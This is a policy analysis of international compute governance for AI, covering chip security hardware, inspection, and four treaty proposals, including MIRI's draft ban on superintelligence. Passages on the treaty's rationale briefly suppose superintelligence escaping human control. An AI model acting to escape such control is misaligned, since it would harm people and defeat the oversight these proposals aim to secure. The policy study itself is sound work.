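Nvidia cannot prove that a secret design contains no back door, but it could let others inspect the design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a study of hardware for international agreements, recommend building the security parts from open-source projects such as OpenTitan, whose designs anyone can examine. They admit that experts might still miss a subtle flaw. Some people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, even though both were public. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that rival countries design the parts together and justify each choice. If the countries can't cooperate that far, each could supply its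 own security processor, and the device would lock unless the two processors agreed. This might raise the cost of the security parts from about 5 per cent of the chip's cost to about 10 per cent.

A factory may also depart from an open design, so someone must test finished products. If inspectors examine one device in every 1,000 at random, and a factory has altered n devices, the chance that they examine at least one altered device is 1 − 0.999<sup>n</sup>. For 1,000 altered devices this is 63 per cent, but for 100 it is less than 10 per cent. Sampling is therefore more likely to reveal large-scale tampering than a few chips altered for a particular customer.

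Shared keys are meant to address worries about who controls an off-switch that everyone knows exists. Several governments would each hold part of the authority, so that none could disable a chip alone. Whether this works depends on whether they must agree to disable a chip or to keep it running. Suppose five governments must all sign each renewal of a chip's licence. Any one of them can then shut down the Brazilian hospital by not signing, which is worse than having a single keyholder. If each fails to sign 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the renewal fails 23 per cent of the time. If any three signatures are enough, it fails about once in 900 attempts, and no government can block it alone. Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative, with no prototype and no settled answer to what happens when a keyholder does not respond.

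Law is the best protection against officials introducing a system for one purpose and then using it for another. Congress could prohibit remote disabling, rather than just declining to order it, and could limit the use of the location register to investigations of diversion. It could also give foreign owners a right to appeal, whereas Huizenga's text keeps the exemption from ordinary court review that BIS has under the 2018 export control law. A statute would not reassure everyone, because Congress can repeal it and foreign owners, such as a Brazilian hospital, cannot vote in US elections. Leaving the off-switch out of a chip would protect its owner better than a law against using the switch.

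Inspection needs no new technology, and Ansari rates it as ready now. By counting chips, reading usage records and talking to staff, an inspector can learn things about a hospital's computing that a signal from a chip cannot show. But inspections take a lot of people. Congress's budget office, CBO (2026), expects the Chip Security Act to add work for ten BIS employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That estimate covers writing rules, handling licences and preparing reports, not visiting data centres. In 2002, BIS had a backlog of about 700 computer checks. Foreign owners would also accept inspectors from an independent body more readily than employees of Nvidia or BIS, who might learn a competitor's secrets. If Singapore fell out with Washington, it could send the inspectors home without its university's computers being switched off.

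## Proposals for limits that bind every country

US chip controls leave American companies free to build as much as they like, which gives people in China little reason to accept them. A limit that also stopped American companies would be easier to defend abroad, and it might work better, at least against dangers that any developer could cause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, a developer somewhere else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

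Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until researchers know how to control it. Their paper includes a draft treaty, the strictest of four proposals for governing compute across borders.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Under it, countries that make advanced chips would sell them in large numbers only to countries whose AI regulation an international agency had approved. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of laws and technical limits that would halt training runs above a certain size. Hendrycks and colleagues would combine chip licensing with deterrence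 between great powers.

The thresholds in the table count the calculations, or operations, in a single training run.

| | Secure Chips Agreement | Pause button | Licensing and deterrence | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Imports of the most advanced chips | Large training runs | Chips for rogue actors, and attempts at AI dominance | Large training runs, unmonitored chips and some research |
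| Threshold | Extra scrutiny above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | For example, 10<sup>25</sup> operations | No fixed number | Approval above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, ban above 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Who decides | Chip-producing countries, guided by the agency | Regulators, advised by experts | Each government for itself | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| Who inspects | The international agency | Auditors and inspectors | Export officers and intelligence services | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors |
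| What outsiders lose | Advanced chips | Chips, through export controls | Chips, and possibly their AI projects | Chips, and possibly their data centres |
| What small users keep | Small-scale computing and ordinary chips | Training below the limit | Lighter licensing for reliable buyers | Up to 16 H100s without monitoring |

The thresholds differ widely. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, a model that anyone can download, took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. That is below Belfield's threshold for extra scrutiny and half the pause button's example limit, but MIRI's treaty would forbid anyone to train another model like it. At $3 per processor-hour and half an H100's top speed, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations costs about $840,000, so the ban would affect small companies and well-funded universities as well as the largest developers. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody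 can predict how large a model must be to become dangerous, and because better methods will let developers do more with the same compute.

### What researchers would keep

Under MIRI's treaty, anyone could own up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without inspection. At half their top speed, these chips would take a week to reach the amount of computation that requires approval and two years to reach the amount that is banned. Reproducing a small model such as Pythia-1B takes about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, so much academic work would fit within these limits.

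The Singapore university with 500 H100s would face much heavier duties than BIS now imposes on it. It would have to keep the chips in a declared facility, where a training run could pass the threshold for approval in less than six hours. For each run above the threshold, the university would have to open its code and training data to inspection, use only methods on an approved list and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Under a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the university could train a model for seven months without reaching the threshold.

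The treaty would also ban research into better ways of training general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take only about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> after four years, and someone with 16 H100s could train it in nine days. Without the ban, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines, eventually including home computers. The ban would prevent this while the treaty lasted, which could be decades.

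Such a ban would reverse the protection that US export law gives to research that scientists intend to publish. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work, although research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. A US law enacting the ban would probably face the same free-speech challenge as the controls on Bernstein's encryption program. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a milder response to better methods, in which experts would lower the threshold when a new model matches an older one with less compute. Researchers could still publish, but the limit would apply to more and more of them.

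### Whether equal rules treat countries equally

MIRI's treaty would require a sacrifice from the United States, whose companies train models far above the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the country would give up its lead in AI. American officials therefore could not fairly be accused of using the ban to pull further ahead.

Belfield's agreement would bind the United States less firmly. He wants American developers to accept regulation too, but a country that failed to regulate would be punished by losing access to advanced chips, and only the United States and four of its partners (Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) could impose this penalty. It is hard to imagine Taiwan refusing to supply American companies because Washington had weakened its AI rules. Belfield also expects the inspecting agency to consist of American allies, without China, at least at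 first. He argues that his agreement would still be fairer to China than the 2024 controls, since China could regain access by meeting a published standard. But BIS began reviewing some sales to China case by case in January 2026, so the agreement might no longer be an improvement for Chinese buyers.

Deterrence restrains the United States and China similarly, since each can threaten the other's data centres. It gives little protection to countries that cannot carry out such a threat.

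Even a ceiling that applied equally to everyone could preserve an existing advantage. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, the owners of these models could keep using and selling them, while a company in Brazil could not train a competing model. The company could adapt an open model using no more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and it would need approval for most of that range.

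The same problem arises with chips. The treaty would let the United States and China cap world production at roughly what owners need to replace old chips, plus "modest expansion". If every owner only replaced its old chips, China's share of the world's AI compute would stay at about 5 per cent, by Epoch AI's estimate. The treaty could reduce this inequality by reserving the expansion for countries with few chips.

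This ban is still morally different from the American controls in an important way, because it could also protect the people it restricts. Under the controls, a hospital in Shanghai gives something up mainly for other people's safety, but if superintelligence might kill everyone, a worldwide ban protects the hospital's patients too. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI outperforms people at every task. Anyone who accepts that estimate has a strong reason to support the ban, even if it requires great sacrifices. But for someone who thinks the chance is one in a million, the ban would mean giving up better medicines for almost no added safety, and applying it equally to every country would not justify that.

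### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain

Three of the four proposals model an AI agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), as does an earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Hendrycks and colleagues also draw on the NPT for their controls on rogue actors. The NPT has been in force since 1970 and has 191 members, but it recognises as nuclear powers only the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. In return for the other members not acquiring nuclear weapons, these five must share peaceful nuclear technology and pursue disarmament talks.

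The nuclear powers and their suppliers have partly kept their promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, also helps poorer countries use nuclear methods in medicine and farming. But while its members must fund inspections, much of the technical help depends on voluntary contributions, so poor countries can be less certain of the help than of the inspections.

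The record on disarmament is worse. The United States and Russia have dismantled tens of thousands of warheads since the 1980s, but all five recognised nuclear powers still have weapons and none has set a date for giving them up. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026.

Some countries have done fairly well outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them after it withdrew. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control nuclear exports, gave India an exemption that let it buy civilian nuclear technology without giving up its weapons. Countries that had accepted the treaty's restrictions could reasonably ask what they had gained.

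MIRI's proposed treaty improves on the nuclear bargain by requiring the United States and China to stop large training runs when it takes effect, rather than promise to negotiate about them later. But it offers compute-poor countries much less. Members could normally buy chips from each other, but nobody would have to supply or pay for them, so a hospital in Malawi could be allowed to buy chips and still be unable to afford them. Members could buy chipmaking equipment only if both the United States and China agreed, which would make it hard for a new country to enter the industry.

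Belfield wants his proposed agency to promote access to AI as well as inspect it. He points to a French commission's proposals for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing in developing countries. If the whole fund were spent on H100s at about $30,000 each, it would buy roughly 20,000, or 200 for each of 100 countries. Those chips would be useful to universities but would not allow the countries to compete with the leading companies.

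A promise to provide computing power would be easier to check than a promise to negotiate disarmament. A treaty could state how many processor-hours each poor country must receive every year and who must pay for them. It could also relax the recipients' obligations if the hours were not provided. Without such terms, poor countries would have little reason to expect better treatment than under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

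### What happens to countries that refuse

Under Belfield's agreement, a country that refused to regulate its developers would lose access to new chips. Since chips improve quickly, it would fall behind within a few years, but it could regain access by meeting the standard. He expects Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent this if they do not have effective regulation by then. Still, the penalty is mostly a refusal to sell, which is the easiest kind of pressure to justify.

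MIRI's proposed treaty goes much further. If other measures failed, members could attack a country's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres to stop it from developing superintelligence. They would have to act proportionately, explain themselves publicly and stop when the danger ended. Withdrawing from the treaty would not help the target, because a country that withdrew would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

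The treaty would also presume that anyone who exceeded its training limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, so a non-member that trained a similar model for its schools could become a legitimate target, although people have used GPT-4 for years without catastrophe.

Scher and colleagues base this power on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That article refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and training a language model is not an armed attack. Just war theory also requires an attack to be at least imminent. The drafters could reply that nobody would get a second chance after superintelligence escaped human control, so waiting for certainty would be reckless. This is a serious argument for stopping a project close to superintelligence, but a poor one for bombing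 a project whose only known offence is exceeding a deliberately cautious limit.

The Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 have been cited as a precedent for enforcing limits by force. But Iran was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time, so other governments might conclude that joining an inspection treaty does not protect them from attack, and that they would be safer hiding their chips.

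Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to threaten each other's AI projects even without a treaty. They prefer cyberattacks to missiles and advise governments to build large data centres far from cities. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities it would forbid, and because each side would suspect the other of cheating. MIRI's proposed treaty is meant to meet that objection with inspections and the threat of force. It would also let governments know in advance which projects their rivals would tolerate, which is an advantage over pure deterrence.

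### Who would control the limit

A ceiling on training could weaken the leading AI companies, because they could no longer use their money to build ever larger models. Scher and colleagues argue that without a ban, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. Preventing that would greatly benefit anyone worried about the concentration of power.

But the treaty would give the United States and China far more power than other countries. They would be the only initial members of its Executive Council. Together they could amend the treaty for every member, while other governments could only make recommendations. They would also receive all the information the technical body collected. If a Kenyan company trained a medium-sized model, officials from both countries could learn how it worked, but Kenya would have no equal right to learn about American or Chinese companies'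 models.

The treaty's procedures would also give the two countries considerable protection. Any government could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspected site, but both council members would have to approve it. China could therefore block an American request to inspect a suspected secret data centre in China, and the United States could block a request to inspect one in Nevada. Each would still have its intelligence services and its inspectors at declared sites. Smaller countries would have no veto, and most would have no spy satellites.

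Scher and colleagues argue that this arrangement is realistic because no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers. That is a reason to give both a strong voice, but it doesn't justify giving the other members so little say. Members could elect several more countries to the council and let a large majority approve an inspection over one country's objection. The United States and China might refuse to join on those terms, but other countries would have more reason to trust the result.

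Belfield's plans carry a different risk. Alongside the Secure Chips Agreement, he explores a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would train the most advanced models. It would eventually absorb their separate projects. He considers this more legitimate, safer and better protected against misuse than a private or purely national project, but less feasible than either. His closest comparison is the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners' access to the technology depended partly on how much they paid.

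Such a project could stop any one company or president from controlling the best AI, if the allied governments had real votes. But people outside the alliance would have one supplier instead of several competing ones. A university in Indonesia that can now choose between American companies might have to accept whatever terms the project offered.

### The political prospects

Scher and colleagues admitted in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to accept a halt. They did find some public support. Late that year, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. However, signing a statement is much easier than giving up a new model, so the signatures are weak evidence that voters would support the treaty's terms.

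In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI. The announcement resembles the beginning of MIRI's staged plan, in which the two countries would make a joint declaration and share limited information before negotiating binding limits. Talks may reduce the risk of misunderstanding, but the US government has refused to slow AI development. China has little reason to accept limits that American companies would ignore.

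American policy has since moved towards more one-sided control, with the remote-access rule in November and the plans for the defence bill in December. These measures could give Washington something to trade in a negotiation, but they could also convince Beijing that Americans want limits only for others.

Some of the same measures could help inspectors later. Belfield's first step towards his agreement is a register of advanced chips, which he thinks could begin with reports from only six companies. American officials could use the register in the Chip Security Act to locate chips in Malaysia, but Malaysia would get no information from it about chips in Texas. To support a treaty, a register would have to cover chips in both countries and be open to inspectors from other countries.

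International inspection may also take a long time to arrange. The IAEA began work in 1957, but governments did not agree on its standard model for inspections until the early 1970s. Soviet leaders resisted inspections on their territory for much of the Cold War, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. AI companies have similar secrets to protect. Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades to build. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that developers could build dangerously capable AI as early as 2027 or 2028, so if both are right, a full treaty would come too late.

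In the second stage of MIRI's plan, the American and Chinese governments would notify each other before their developers began training runs above an agreed size. They could start doing this sooner. It would not stop any dangerous project, and without inspections either side could cheat. But neither country would have to give up any compute, and American companies would have the same duty as Chinese ones.
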